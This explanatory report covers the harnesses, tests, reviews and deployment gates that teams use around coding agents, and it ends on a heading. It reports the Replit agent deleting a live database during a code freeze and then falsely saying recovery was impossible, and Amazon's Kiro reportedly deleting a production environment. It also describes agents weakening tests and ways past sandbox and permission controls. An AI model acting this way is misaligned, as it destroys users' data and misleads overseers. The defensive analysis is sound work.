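# How engineering teams make the output of coding agents trustworthy

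## What a coding agent is and what surrounds it

A coding agent is a language model that changes software by calling tools in a loop, using each result to choose the next call. The tools let it search and edit files and run programs, so a person can ask for a bug fix in ordinary language and get back changed code instead of advice. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are examples. The software and files around the model are called its harness. They provide its context and tools, limit what it can do and check its work.

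Teams that use coding agents need reason to trust code that no person typed and perhaps no person has read in full. Some of that reason comes from the model's skill, and much of the rest comes from the arrangements around it: how people state the task, what the agent can touch, which tests its work must pass, what record remains, who reviews the change and how it reaches users. Stripe, Cloudflare, Vercel and other companies have publicly described such arrangements.

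### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the version of Codex that runs on a developer's own computer handles a request. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version when it passes a set length.

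Nothing in this loop guarantees a good result. It ends when the model produces a closing message, such as a note that it has added the requested file, and the harness returns control to the user whether or not the message is true. The model works only from its training and its prompt, so a rule that the team never wrote down, or wrote in a file that the agent did not open, may have no effect on the change. Shortening the conversation may also drop a condition that the user set at the start. The tool calls act on real files and systems, so they can do damage before anyone sees the result.

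A capable model can still deliver a change that fails in some cases, or run a command along the way that deletes something it shouldn't. The change can also work perfectly but solve a problem nobody had. Better models make some of these errors rarer, but they cannot reliably infer a requirement that nobody stated.

### How a change enters a product

Coding agents' work usually goes through the same procedures that software teams have long used to handle changes. The team keeps the product's code in a repository, which stores the files and their past versions. The main branch is the shared copy from which the team normally builds the product. A developer or an agent works on a separate branch so that unfinished work does not affect the main one. When the work is ready, its author opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that other people can read line by line and comment on. Merging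 the pull request makes those changes part of the main branch.

A proposed change can go through several checks before it is merged. Continuous integration (CI) is the automated system that builds and tests each proposed change. The tests are small programs that run part of the product and compare the outcome with the expected one. A team can make a CI result a required check, which means the platform that hosts the repository blocks the merge until the check passes. Rules like this for a named branch are called branch protection, and they can require people's approval as well as passing tests. A code owner is a person or team whose approval the rules require for changes to given files. For example, a payments team might own the code that charges customers' cards.

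Merged code reaches users only when the team deploys it, which means installing a new release on the machines that serve those users. Some teams deploy after every merge, while others collect changes for days or weeks before deploying them.

Teams commonly undo a bad change in one of two ways. A revert is a new change that undoes a merged change in the code. A rollback returns the running service to an earlier release. Rolling back is often quicker, but it leaves the fault in the main branch, so the next release will bring it back unless someone has reverted the change or fixed the fault. Neither method can undo effects such as emails already sent.

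### One bug fix through seven stages

Suppose a county library in the American Midwest emails borrowers whose books are overdue. Borrowers complain that the email arrives on the morning of the due date, when they still have all day to return the book. An engineer gives the bug to a coding agent. The work from complaint to deployed fix has seven stages, which overlap in practice.

| Stage | Question | Error it can catch |
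|---|---|---|
| Task intent | What does the requester want, and what would count as done? | A good solution to the wrong problem |
| Boundaries | What may the agent read, change, run or reach? | A mistaken command that would do damage |
| Tool execution | What happens when the code runs? | Code that crashes, or an edit with no effect |
| Evaluation | Does the change meet the intent and leave the rest intact? | A missed requirement, or a new fault elsewhere |
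| Observability | What did the agent do on the way? | An assurance with no work behind it |
| Human review | Should this change join the product? | A conflict with plans or knowledge outside the code |
| Deployment | Does it work for real users, and can the team undo it? | A fault that appears only in real use |

Task intent covers what the requester wants, why, under which constraints, and what would count as done. If the engineer writes only that overdue emails go out a day early, the agent may delay every email by a day, including the reminder that borrowers get three days before the due date. A fuller request would specify that a book due on Friday becomes overdue on Saturday and that reminders and fines must stay as they are. It would also ask for a test that shows no overdue email on Friday and one on Saturday. OpenAI's *Building an AI-Native Engineering Team*, a guide for engineering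 managers, suggests that teams also use agents at this stage to compare a specification with the existing code and flag ambiguities.

The agent needs the email code and some invented borrowers for this job. It does not need the real borrower list or the live mail server, and without access to them it cannot email 40,000 people by accident. The team can set this boundary in two ways. An advisory control is a written instruction, such as a line in the project's instruction file that forbids contact with the mail server. The agent will probably follow it but can ignore it. An enforced control is a limit that software outside the model applies regardless of the model's output. Here, the agent's machine might have no password for the mail server and no network route to it.

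A common enforced control is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files, networks and credentials a program can reach. A team can also install a hook, a script that runs at a set point in the agent's work and can allow an action, block it or ask a person. Codex combines advisory and enforced controls. According to Bolin, its harness writes a description of the permissions into the prompt, and a sandbox restricts the commands that go through Codex's own shell tool. Tools that a user connects from other suppliers are outside that sandbox and must enforce their own limits. A team whose agent runs in a sandbox should therefore ask which tools the sandbox covers.

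Running tools lets the agent check the model's guesses against the actual software. The agent finds a comparison that counts a book as overdue if its due date is today or earlier, changes it to "earlier than today" and runs the program. If the agent had edited an old file that the product no longer uses, the Friday email would still appear in the output, and the harness would return that output to the model so it could look again.

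To evaluate the repair, the agent adds the Friday and Saturday test and runs it with all the existing ones. A test of the fines fails. Years earlier, a programmer had noticed that fines came out one day too high and subtracted a day in the fines code without correcting the underlying rule. With the rule repaired, that subtraction makes every fine one day too low. The agent removes it and the tests pass.

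A passing result is only as reliable as the test that produced it. OpenAI advises engineers to look for stubbed tests, which are placeholders that do no real checking, and to confirm that a new test fails before the agent writes the code to make it pass. A failing test can also mislead. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a night when 49 CI runs failed on a social app for live-music fans. Agents had written the test suite, nobody owned the test data, and pull requests failed for reasons unrelated to their contents.

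Besides testing the product, a team can test the agent and its configuration with evals, which are repeatable tasks with scoring rules. The library's engineers could turn this bug into an eval by restoring the old code, giving the agent the same request and scoring whether its repair handles both the emails and the fines. They might run it whenever they switch models or rewrite the instruction file. OpenAI recommends a similar method for choosing an AI review tool, in which a team saves exemplary pull requests with the comments engineers left on them and measures each tool against the set. A good eval score is evidence of how an agent tends to perform, but the team still needs product tests to find out whether a particular change works.

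Observability depends on records, chiefly the agent trace, which holds an agent's messages, tool calls and results during a task. Suppose an agent claims in its final message that the new test failed on the old code. An engineer who reads the trace can find out in a minute or two that the agent wrote the test after making the fix and never ran it on the old code. The fix may well be right, but nobody yet knows whether the test can detect the bug.

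The agent now opens a pull request, and an engineer reviews it. The reviewer remembers that the library board has promised borrowers a grace period from January, which will differ between adult and children's books. A fixed rule would need replacing within weeks, so the reviewer asks for a setting that staff can adjust. No test could have caught this, because the agent met the request exactly as written. Branch protection can require an approval, but it can't ensure that the reviewer reads the change carefully.

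After the merge, the team deploys the change to two of the county's twelve libraries and watches the production telemetry. This consists of the logs, metrics and request traces that show how released software behaves, whoever wrote it. A request trace follows one user's request through the running service. It is different from an agent trace, which records how a change came about and ends when the agent's task ends.

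The telemetry shows another fault. At one of the two libraries, the email program runs at nine in the evening. The server uses universal time, where it is already the next day, so borrowers there still get the overdue email on the evening of the due date. The tests missed this because each one supplied the date by hand. The new release is still better than the old one, so the team leaves it running. If the new release had emailed every borrower in the county, the team would have rolled back at once and then reverted the change.

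The production failure now becomes the intent for a new task, which is to judge whether a book is overdue by the library's local date and to add a test that runs at nine in the evening. The seven stages begin again with that request, forming a loop around the agent's own smaller loop. Agents can also help investigate failures. OpenAI describes giving them access to logs so that they can start from an error, search the code for its cause and look through the change history for the edit that introduced it. Engineers then check the diagnosis and approve the fix.

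### How much code agents write, and why checking limits it

Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. The daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to the filing, as reported in the Chinese financial news item *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (金融界, 2026). The Decoder reported that Claude's share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Anthropic builds the tool and is probably far ahead of most companies, but agents are spreading elsewhere too. Anthropic reports that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025.

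These figures count code, which is a poor measure of finished work. The Decoder reported an eightfold increase per engineer for the second quarter of 2026 and said the real productivity gain was unclear. A rise from eightfold to 45-fold between consecutive quarters is unlikely to reflect an equal rise in useful software.

People's capacity to check code has not grown nearly as fast. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer who created Claude Code, as saying he shipped 22 agent-written pull requests one day and 27 the day before. At fifteen minutes each, the 27 would take a reviewer nearly seven hours, while OpenAI says the average developer spends two to five hours a week on code review. Webster's *AI Works, Pull Requests Don’t* describes massive agent-written pull requests as a severe bottleneck for human reviewers. The load on machines has grown too, and Anthropic's *Agentic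 coding is straining CI* reports that "CI job volume increased 25x over 6 months".

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, identify human attention as the bottleneck for agent output. By August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), adds that agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Hochstein connects its findings to an old lesson from safety science, that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

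According to the Korean summary, the study also found that engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than code written by people. This is somewhat reassuring about quality, but reverts reflect only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. If reviewers are short of time, some faults will stay in the code uncounted.

One response is to limit human review. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, says that verification, code review and security have replaced typing code as the constraints. On Fung's team, Claude handles style, catches bugs and adds tests, while people with the relevant expertise review legal questions and security-sensitive code. Fung expects this division to keep changing as models improve.

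## Anthropic's playbook for recording and enforcing each stage

Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* is a guide for large companies, especially regulated ones, that want to rebuild their software process around coding agents. SDLC stands for software development lifecycle, the steps that take software from an idea to a running product. On August 28, 2026, *Implementing the Anthropic AI-Native SDLC Playbook* (Boguslavski, 2026) described the guide as just published. A later course version corrects some of the original examples.

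Under the proposal, every stage leaves a file or other record in the repository, and the next stage starts from that record. Software outside the model enforces any rule that must hold every time. Anthropic sells Claude Code, the agent that nearly every step relies on, and the playbook ends with a link to its sales team. The playbook draws on work with customers and does not document how Anthropic releases its own products. It is a detailed proposal, and its main example is an illustration.

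### From intent to specification to plan

The example is an insurance company whose customers phone to ask where their claims are. Staff spend about a third of their call time on these questions. J. Ortiz, who works in claims operations, wants customers to find the answer in the online portal.

In Anthropic's *Capture intent*, the person with the idea describes the problem to Claude in ordinary language, answers questions about scope and users, and corrects the draft. The resulting file, intent.md, sets out the problem, the desired outcome, and the people and systems affected in about a dozen lines. These include two constraints, that the portal session must hold no new personal data and that customers must log in as they do now, and an open question about whether outside loss adjusters need access too.

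The product owner, who decides what the portal should do, accepts the file by merging it. That merge can start an automatic job in which Claude writes a specification, spec.md. The version in Anthropic's *Requirements and design* has four numbered requirements:

- R1: a signed-in customer sees the status, next step and expected date of each open claim.
- R2: the status is one of four values, from "received" to "paid".
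- R3: the service sends the portal no fields except these three.
- R4: the information on screen must never be more than 60 seconds out of date.

The specification then contains a design, an account of how it meets each constraint, and a list of concerns with a team responsible for each. One concern is that the portal design policy requires a date beside every status, while the brand policy forbids presenting a payment date as a commitment. Claude proposes the label "Estimated date" and refers the question to the compliance team. Loss adjusters have no portal account, so Claude leaves them out of the specification and refers their case to the security team.

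After the product owner settles the concerns and accepts the specification, an engineer opens Claude Code in plan mode, where the agent can read the code but not edit it. The plan.md in Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* lists three files to change, the order of work, the main risk and the proof that the work is done.

| File | Contents | Who accepts it | What acceptance starts |
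|---|---|---|---|
| intent.md | Problem, outcome, constraints, open questions | Product owner | Claude writes the specification |
| spec.md | Requirements, design, concerns | Product owner | An engineer and Claude write the plan |
| plan.md | Files to change, order, risks, proof | Engineer, or a technical lead for riskier work | Claude edits the code |

All three files are in version control, so an auditor can see who asked for a change, who approved it and what the agent produced. Many companies already keep such records in systems like Jira. Anthropic advises them to name one authoritative system for each kind of record and link the copies to it.

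The chain can carry a technical limit from one stage to the next. The insurer's older claims system accepts only 50 requests a second. According to the specification, caching each answer in the portal for 60 seconds should keep traffic under that limit, though nobody has load tested it. The plan lists the limit as a risk and requires the cache. In the course's example code review, an automated reviewer finds that the new panel contradicts the plan by making a fresh request every time it appears on screen. Anthropic points out that a reviewer who saw only the code changes couldn't have checked them against the plan.

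The example also has a gap that the course does not mention. None of the four numbered requirements protects the older system. R4 sets a maximum age for the information, which a panel with no cache would meet. The plan's proof consists of a screenshot and tests for the four claim states, neither of which would reveal a missing cache. Later in the course, the cache disappears and the service starts to fail.

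Anthropic recommends updating plan.md in the same commit whenever the code departs from it. This keeps the record accurate, but it also lets an agent change the plan to match its own mistake. A reviewer who compares the final code with the final plan would then find no conflict, so the reviewer should also check what changed in the plan after the engineer accepted it.

### Five layers of control

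The files above record people's decisions. Five more layers influence or limit what the agent does while it works. The first two are advisory.

CLAUDE.md is the instruction file that Claude Code reads at the start of each session. A sample file for a payments service holds build commands, conventions such as the number type to use for money, and mistakes Claude has made before. Anthropic recommends adding a correction when Claude makes the same mistake twice, and keeping the file under a page. It warns that Claude follows longer files less reliably and may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. OpenAI also keeps its instruction files short and uses them to direct agents to longer documents.

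A skill is a folder of instructions that Claude loads when a task calls for them. The insurer has a skill for its programming interfaces, which includes a rule that fields tagged as personal data must not appear in logs or error messages. Anthropic's *Skills as institutional knowledge* advises backing a skill with an enforced check if its policy must always hold.

For the rule on personal data, that check starts with a hook that runs a script after each edit to the relevant files. The script looks for tagged fields in log calls. The hook cannot undo the edit, but it gives Claude the file, line number and field so that Claude can fix the line. Only Claude's editing tools trigger the hook, so a shell command can change the same file without being checked. Anthropic therefore also runs the script as a required check on every pull request, which is the stronger safeguard because it examines the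 code regardless of how it was changed.

Permission rules allow a tool or command, deny it or make Claude Code ask first. The harness enforces these rules and checks denials first, so a narrow permission cannot create an exception to a broad ban. Rules for shell commands match the command's text. Anthropic cautions that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", since another command can start the same program without matching the rule.

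The last layer is the operating-system sandbox, which restricts what a command can do while it runs, however the command is worded. UT Austin's slides on agent permissions treat the sandbox as the real barrier and permission rules as finer control on top of it.

### Why denying a web tool leaves the network open

If the insurer denies WebFetch, the Claude Code tool for reading web pages, Claude can still run shell commands that open network connections. Package managers do this to download code, and Claude can write a short script that does the same. The playbook's sample settings also deny curl and wget, two common download commands, but no such list can cover every program. An approved command like "make test" also runs whatever commands the project's files specify.

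The sandbox restricts network access itself, so it doesn't need a list of programs. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network space with no connection to the outside. On macOS, the operating system by default blocks every connection except one to a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. On both systems, traffic can leave only through the proxy, which checks the destination's name against a list. If a test script tries to send files to an unlisted server, the connection fails, whichever program opened it. Anthropic explains that the limits also cover any programs the script starts.

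According to Anthropic, the sandbox is off by default, and if it cannot start, Claude Code normally runs commands without it. Claude may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. The playbook's sample settings change all three behaviors. They also block access to the folders that hold login keys, because a sandboxed command can otherwise read most files on the machine.

The original sample had another gap, because an engineer could approve destinations beyond the two it listed when prompted. The later course adds a setting that blocks every unlisted destination without prompting. The proxy still does not inspect encrypted traffic by default, so it would not detect private data being sent to an approved server. Claude's own file and web tools, its hooks and any local tool servers run outside the sandbox. Codex has a similar gap with third-party tools.

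A company delivers these rules through managed settings, which take priority over an engineer's own. Engineers can still exempt particular commands from the sandbox, and on a device the company does not manage, they can get around settings that arrive from the online admin console. Anthropic's *Hooks as approval gates*, from the later course, is more cautious than the original playbook, which claims that engineers "cannot edit or override any of it". If the company uses both the console and device management, setting even one policy in the console makes Claude Code ignore nearly all the settings delivered through device management, without warning.

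One managed setting in the sample can switch off other controls. It allows only hooks that the managed settings define or force on, so hooks stored in a repository stop running, including the one that checks for personal data. The original sample imposed this restriction without defining a managed hook, so a company that copied all the original samples unchanged would have disabled its own production gate. The later version defines the gate in the managed settings and warns about the other hooks. A team that adopts such settings should attempt a few forbidden actions on a test system to find out which controls are running.

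### A failing test that the agent cannot edit

An agent that has to make a test pass can repair the code or weaken the test. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* sets out a procedure for bug fixes that rules out the second course:

1. Claude writes a test that reproduces the bug.
2. Claude runs the test, and the engineer confirms that it fails for the expected reason.
3. The engineer or Claude commits the test to the repository.
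4. Claude changes the product code until the test passes, while a hook blocks edits to test files.

In the library example, the committed test would show a borrower receiving an overdue email on the due date itself. A reviewer could see from the repository's history that the test came before the fix. A CI run on that commit would also show that the test failed at that point, which the history alone does not.

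A passing result under these conditions shows that the product now behaves as expected in the case the test covers. Anthropic calls it proof that the bug is gone, which is too strong, because code written to recognize only that case would also pass. If the test expects the wrong thing, the hook keeps that error in place. A person should therefore read the test before the agent starts the repair.

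The block may have the same gap as the hook for personal data. If it covers only the editing tools, a shell command can still change the test, so the pull request needs a second check that the test matches the one committed earlier. Some repairs also require changes to old tests because the product's intended behavior has changed. A person then has to lift the block.

Some evidence suggests that access to test results helps agents. CircleCI's *AI + SDLC Experiments · Resource Library* reports ten controlled experiments with the same agent, model and task, varying only whether the agent could see the CI results. With access, the share of its code that passed CI rose from 20% to 100%. However, ten experiments are few, and CircleCI sells CI services. Passing was also the measure of success, and an agent that can edit the tests may pass by weakening them, which makes it more important to protect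 the tests.

### Evals for the agent's own instructions

An edit to CLAUDE.md can change what the agent does in every later session, but the product's tests do not cover such edits. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* proposes a suite of 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work, each with a prompt and a set of checks. CI runs the suite every night and whenever someone proposes a change to CLAUDE.md, skills or hooks. Anthropic notes that an eval of an agent tests the harness and the model together, so the team can also run the suite before switching models.

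Each eval starts with the code as it stood before the original task, plus the new instructions. The CI job deletes the evals from the agent's copy of the repository so the agent does not come across the checks. It grades the work from a separate copy made before the run.

In the worked case, the insurer's CLAUDE.md contains a line that forbids logging whole requests or responses. An engineer deletes the line to keep the file short. It looks redundant because a skill and a hook already keep tagged personal data out of the logs. When the suite then has Claude add logging to the claim status service, Claude logs the entire response. The policy script passes because none of the response's three fields is tagged as personal data. But the "next step" field is free text, and in the test data it contains a customer's phone number. A check that reads the log output catches this, so the eval fails,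 although the other four checks pass, and the line goes back into the file.

The written instruction had covered a case that the enforced control missed. The script can check only for tagged fields, while the instruction prohibited whole responses regardless of content. A team therefore cannot assume that a hook makes the matching instruction unnecessary.

The sample suite blocks a change unless every eval passes. That rule would be hard to meet with a full suite, because an agent's results vary between runs. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each eval, it would have about a 36% chance (0.95<sup>20</sup>) of passing 20 evals and about an 8% chance of passing 50, so with 50 evals most harmless edits would fail. Anthropic allows a lower threshold for a suite of this size, but then 49 passes out of 50 would be acceptable even if the one failure exposed customer data. A team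 could instead run each eval several times and allow no failures on the most serious ones.

### The gate before production

Before a change reaches production, someone has to approve the merge. GitHub can count a bot's approval toward the required number of reviews. Anthropic therefore recommends requiring approval from human code owners and keeping their credentials away from agents. New commits should cancel earlier approvals.

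For the release itself, the original playbook offers a hook that blocks a shell command if its text contains both "deploy" and "production" and the session has no value in a setting called RELEASE_APPROVAL. Matching words is a weak way to recognize a release. The hook would miss a command that used other words for the release or its destination, a script with a neutral name that performed the release, and any release made through a tool other than the shell. It would also block a harmless search for the two words in a manual. The approval check is also weak, because any text in the setting counts as approval, regardless of who entered it or which version they meant to approve.

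The later course replaces this hook with a gate on the release tool. The insurer has separate deployment servers for development, staging (a rehearsal version of the service) and production, each with its own access token.

- In development, the hook allows every release.
- In staging, it asks the engineer, or allows an automatic release from the main branch because someone has already approved the merge.
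- In production, it requires the number of a change ticket and checks the company's records to confirm that the release manager approved that ticket for that exact version.

Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment* leaves the production release tool off the list of tools the agent may use freely. A release goes through only if a hook explicitly approves it, so Claude Code denies the release if the hook fails to run. The agent may roll back without asking because the team approved that procedure in advance.

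This gate checks a fact about the release, which is much better than checking its wording, but it still runs on the same machine as the agent. Anthropic acknowledges that an engineer who alters the session's environment can change the hook's result, even for production. A server with a misleading name could also pass for the development server. The lesson suggests that the production server check the ticket too. This is probably the most valuable control in the design, because it would apply to agents, engineers and scripts regardless of what their own machines allowed.

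### Responses to production anomalies

After release, the chain starts again. Anthropic's *Closing the loop on metrics* describes an hourly script that compares a measurement, such as the share of requests that end in a server error, with its readings over the past 30 days. The script makes this comparison without a model, using the mean and the standard deviation (σ, or sigma), which measures how far readings usually stray from the mean. How far the measurement is from the mean determines what Claude may do.

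| Reading | Response | Readings this high by chance |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1σ above the mean | The script records it | About four a day |
| More than 2σ above | Claude investigates but can change nothing | About 16 a month |
| More than 3σ above | Claude may open a pull request or run an approved procedure, such as a rollback | About one a month |

The script also checks for slow drift. If four of the last five readings are more than 1σ above the mean, or eight in a row are above the mean, it responds as it would to a 2σ reading. The probabilities in the table assume that readings follow a bell curve. Error rates often sit near zero, jump occasionally and vary with the time of day, so false alarms may be more common than the table suggests. A team can estimate the actual false-alarm rate by running the script on old data before letting it start an agent.

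In the example, the error rate of the claim status service averages 0.2%, with a σ of 0.02 percentage points. The 1σ, 2σ and 3σ limits are therefore 0.22%, 0.24% and 0.26%. At 13:52 a new release cuts the portal's cache time from 60 seconds to zero. Every page view now reaches the older claims system, which starts rejecting requests above its limit of 50 a second. At 14:00 the error rate is 1.9%, which is (1.9 − 0.2) / 0.02 = 85σ above the mean.

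Claude links the errors to the release eight minutes earlier and starts a rollback at 14:02. The previous version is live again at 14:04. Claude then writes a new intent.md with the evidence, the action taken and a question about who asked for live status. The service owner decides whether to fix the problem now, schedule the work or dismiss it.

The recovery was quick partly because of luck. The script runs once an hour, so if the release had gone out at 14:05, the errors could have continued until 15:00. Because σ is small, a rate of 0.27% would also cross the 3σ limit, although it means only seven more failed requests in every 10,000. Since an unusual reading isn't necessarily harmful, a team might also require a minimum amount of harm before allowing a rollback.

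The incident also becomes an eval. The agent is asked to make the panel "feel live", and the eval fails if the agent removes the cache. The check searches the code for a cache setting that begins with a digit from 1 to 9, so a one-second cache would pass even though it would give the older system little protection. Like the original deployment hook, this check tests text rather than behavior. Counting the requests that reach the older system would be a better test.

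Rollback also has limits. In *The AI-Native SDLC Playbook Stops at the Database*, Mashraki praises the playbook as unusually concrete but objects that it does not cover the database. Mashraki builds a database tool and so has an interest in making this point, but the gap is real. If a release deletes a column of customer data, rolling back the code will not restore the data.

### Measures without results, and the case for specifications

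For nearly every practice, Anthropic proposes an early measure and a later one. For intent.md, these are the time from the first conversation to the committed file and the share of files that the product owner accepts. For tests, they include how often agent-written changes pass CI on the first attempt and how often released changes cause failures. The playbook predicts that the time to capture an intent will fall from several weeks to hours, but it gives no results from any company for this or any other measure. Waydev, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, argues that someone has to prove that rework and failure rates improved.

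Some of the proposed measures can also improve for bad reasons. One counts changes to a specification after planning begins, and the count falls if people stop correcting the specification. Another records the time spent waiting for approval, which is shortest when managers approve without reading.

The chain of intent, specification and plan is part of specification-driven development, an approach that Thoughtworks, Amazon's Kiro editor and GitHub's Spec Kit popularized in 2025. PIAIC's *Spec-Driven Development crash course* goes further than the playbook by treating the specification as the source of truth and code as something built from it. The consultancy Xebia argues that even the most capable agent can build the wrong thing without a lasting, explicit specification, but concedes that ad hoc prompts work for small tasks.

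Writing things down has practical advantages. Correcting a paragraph takes less work than replacing finished code. A file also stays intact when the harness shortens a long conversation, and a new session or a different agent can start from it. Reviewers can compare the result with the stated purpose.

Specifications also take time to write and read, and people's attention already limits how much agent work a company can use. The insurer has three documents for a single panel in its portal. An agent can produce a long specification in minutes, and reviewers may be tempted to approve it without reading it closely. A specification that nobody updates after the code changes will mislead the next agent. Careful formatting can also hide an omission, as it does in the insurer's four numbered requirements. For a small or exploratory change, it may be quicker to build something and look at it.

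The available evidence doesn't show how much detail in a specification is worthwhile. PIAIC supports the use of specifications by citing Anthropic's 2026 analysis of about 400,000 agentic coding sessions. But it is hard to isolate the effect of a specification from records of ordinary sessions, because people who write careful ones may also be more experienced or have clearer tasks. CircleCI's comparison held the agent and task constant, but it tested CI feedback, not specifications. In a similar experiment on specifications, an agent would do the same tasks with and without one, and researchers would assess the finished software and count the hours people spent writing and reviewing the specifications.

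Without such results, teams can reasonably decide how much detail to write by considering how much harm a mistake could do. A short intent with a clear test of completion suits most work, and a full specification is easier to justify where several teams must agree or an error would be hard to undo. An added requirement that the portal never send the older system more than 50 requests a second, with a load test to check it, would have helped the insurer more than a longer document.

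## The Replit and AWS incidents and agents' access to production

The outage in Anthropic's playbook is invented, but coding agents have damaged real systems. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, an online community for founders of software companies. In December 2025, according to the Financial Times, another agent deleted a live environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

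Both agents could change production, the systems and data that real users depend on. Changing production normally requires a credential, such as a password, an access token or a role with certain permissions. An agent with a credential can do anything the credential allows, including things nobody asked for.

### A code freeze with nothing behind it

Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had told the agent not to change code without permission. On July 18 the production database turned out to be empty. According to SaaStr, it had held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

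80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's explanation that it ran "npm run db:push" without permission because it "panicked". A command with that name typically changes a database's structure to match the code, which can remove whole tables. The agent also wrote that the database had looked empty beforehand.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain an action produces a plausible account that may not match what led to it. If the database already looked empty, either something else had emptied it or a query had failed, and the explanation doesn't show which. The deletion itself is not in doubt, since NDTV reproduces a post in which Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. Masad called this unacceptable and promised a postmortem.

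The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's July 19 post that "the rollback did work". The Stack pointed out that Replit had documented all along, in its quick-start guide, that a rollback reverses database changes. The agent had no access to that documentation, and SaaStr says the agent's false claim nearly prevented the recovery.

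Lemkin continued the project and tried to impose another freeze on July 20, but the agent broke it within seconds. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters against making changes during the freezes. The Register reports Lemkin's remark about eleven warnings in capital letters alongside a different fault, the agent's creation of a database of 4,000 fictional people. In either case the warnings were advisory, and repeating them did not remove the agent's ability to act.

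| Action | Instruction or permission in force | Enforced control that would have stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed code during the freeze | A written instruction to change nothing without permission | A read-only mode, or a second approval before changes reached the live app |
| The agent deleted live data | The same instruction, with access to one database that served both development and production | Separate production credentials that the agent did not hold, or deletion protection |
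| The agent wrote that recovery was impossible | No check on the claim | A backup that someone had already practiced restoring |

Deletion protection makes a system refuse or delay a deletion until someone removes the protection in a separate step. Separate credentials would have been the most useful control in the Replit incident, but they require separate databases. Lemkin had not realized that the preview version and the live app shared a database.

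Masad announced on July 20 that Replit had begun separating development and production databases automatically. The company also promised a staging environment, one-click restoration, a chat-only planning mode, and better agent access to documentation. SaaStr welcomed most of this but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze, since the user has to choose that mode.

Replit now states that the agent cannot modify the production database. However, when someone publishes the app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to production, including deleted columns and tables. An agent's mistake in development could therefore still remove live data once a person publishes the app. Because the two databases are now separate, the rollback that rescued Lemkin's data restores only the development database. Replit has a different procedure for restoring production data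 to an earlier point, and a team that has practiced only the rollback would be unprepared for a loss of live data.

### What the press and Amazon say about Kiro

The Financial Times published its account of what happened at AWS in February 2026. The account relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and AWS has not released its internal report on the cause.

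In mid-December, according to The Standard's summary of the account, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior Amazon employee told the newspaper that AI tools had been involved in two outages in recent months, both "small but entirely foreseeable". The article, which appears under the heading *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. In both cases, the engineers did not need approval from a second person, which such changes normally require.

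Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting only Cost Explorer, the AWS tool for analyzing spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. No customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that by default Kiro requests authorization before any action, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

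Amazon and the newspaper agree that an AWS service was interrupted in December and that someone's access was too broad. Amazon confirms that it made peer review mandatory for production access afterwards. The reported length of the interruption and the account of the deletion come from the newspaper's sources. Amazon calls the event brief but gives no duration, and it did not say in its public reply whether Kiro deleted anything.

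Amazon disputes the report of a second AWS outage. According to the article, Amazon first said that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later said that the claim that a second event affected AWS was "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident happened in another part of Amazon, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

The dispute over whether the cause was user error or AI error partly mixes two questions. A misconfigured role explains why the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it would choose to do that to fix a problem, if that is what happened. The Decoder argues that Amazon's explanation does not fit well with its adding safeguards only after the incident. But peer review is also a sensible response to an access mistake, so its introduction does not show that the agent was at fault. Either explanation leads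 to much the same precautions for a team deciding what to let agents do.

| Action | Instruction or permission in force | Enforced control that would have stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer used Kiro with too much access | The operator's own role, broader than Amazon expected | A separate, narrower credential for the agent |
| Kiro reportedly deleted and recreated the environment | Permission to make changes, under the same role | Deletion protection on the production environment |
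| The change reportedly went ahead without a second person | No second approval required | A mandatory second approval, which Amazon later introduced |
| The service reportedly took 13 hours to return | Recovery arrangements not public | A tested backup and a rehearsed way to rebuild the service |

### A token meant for another job

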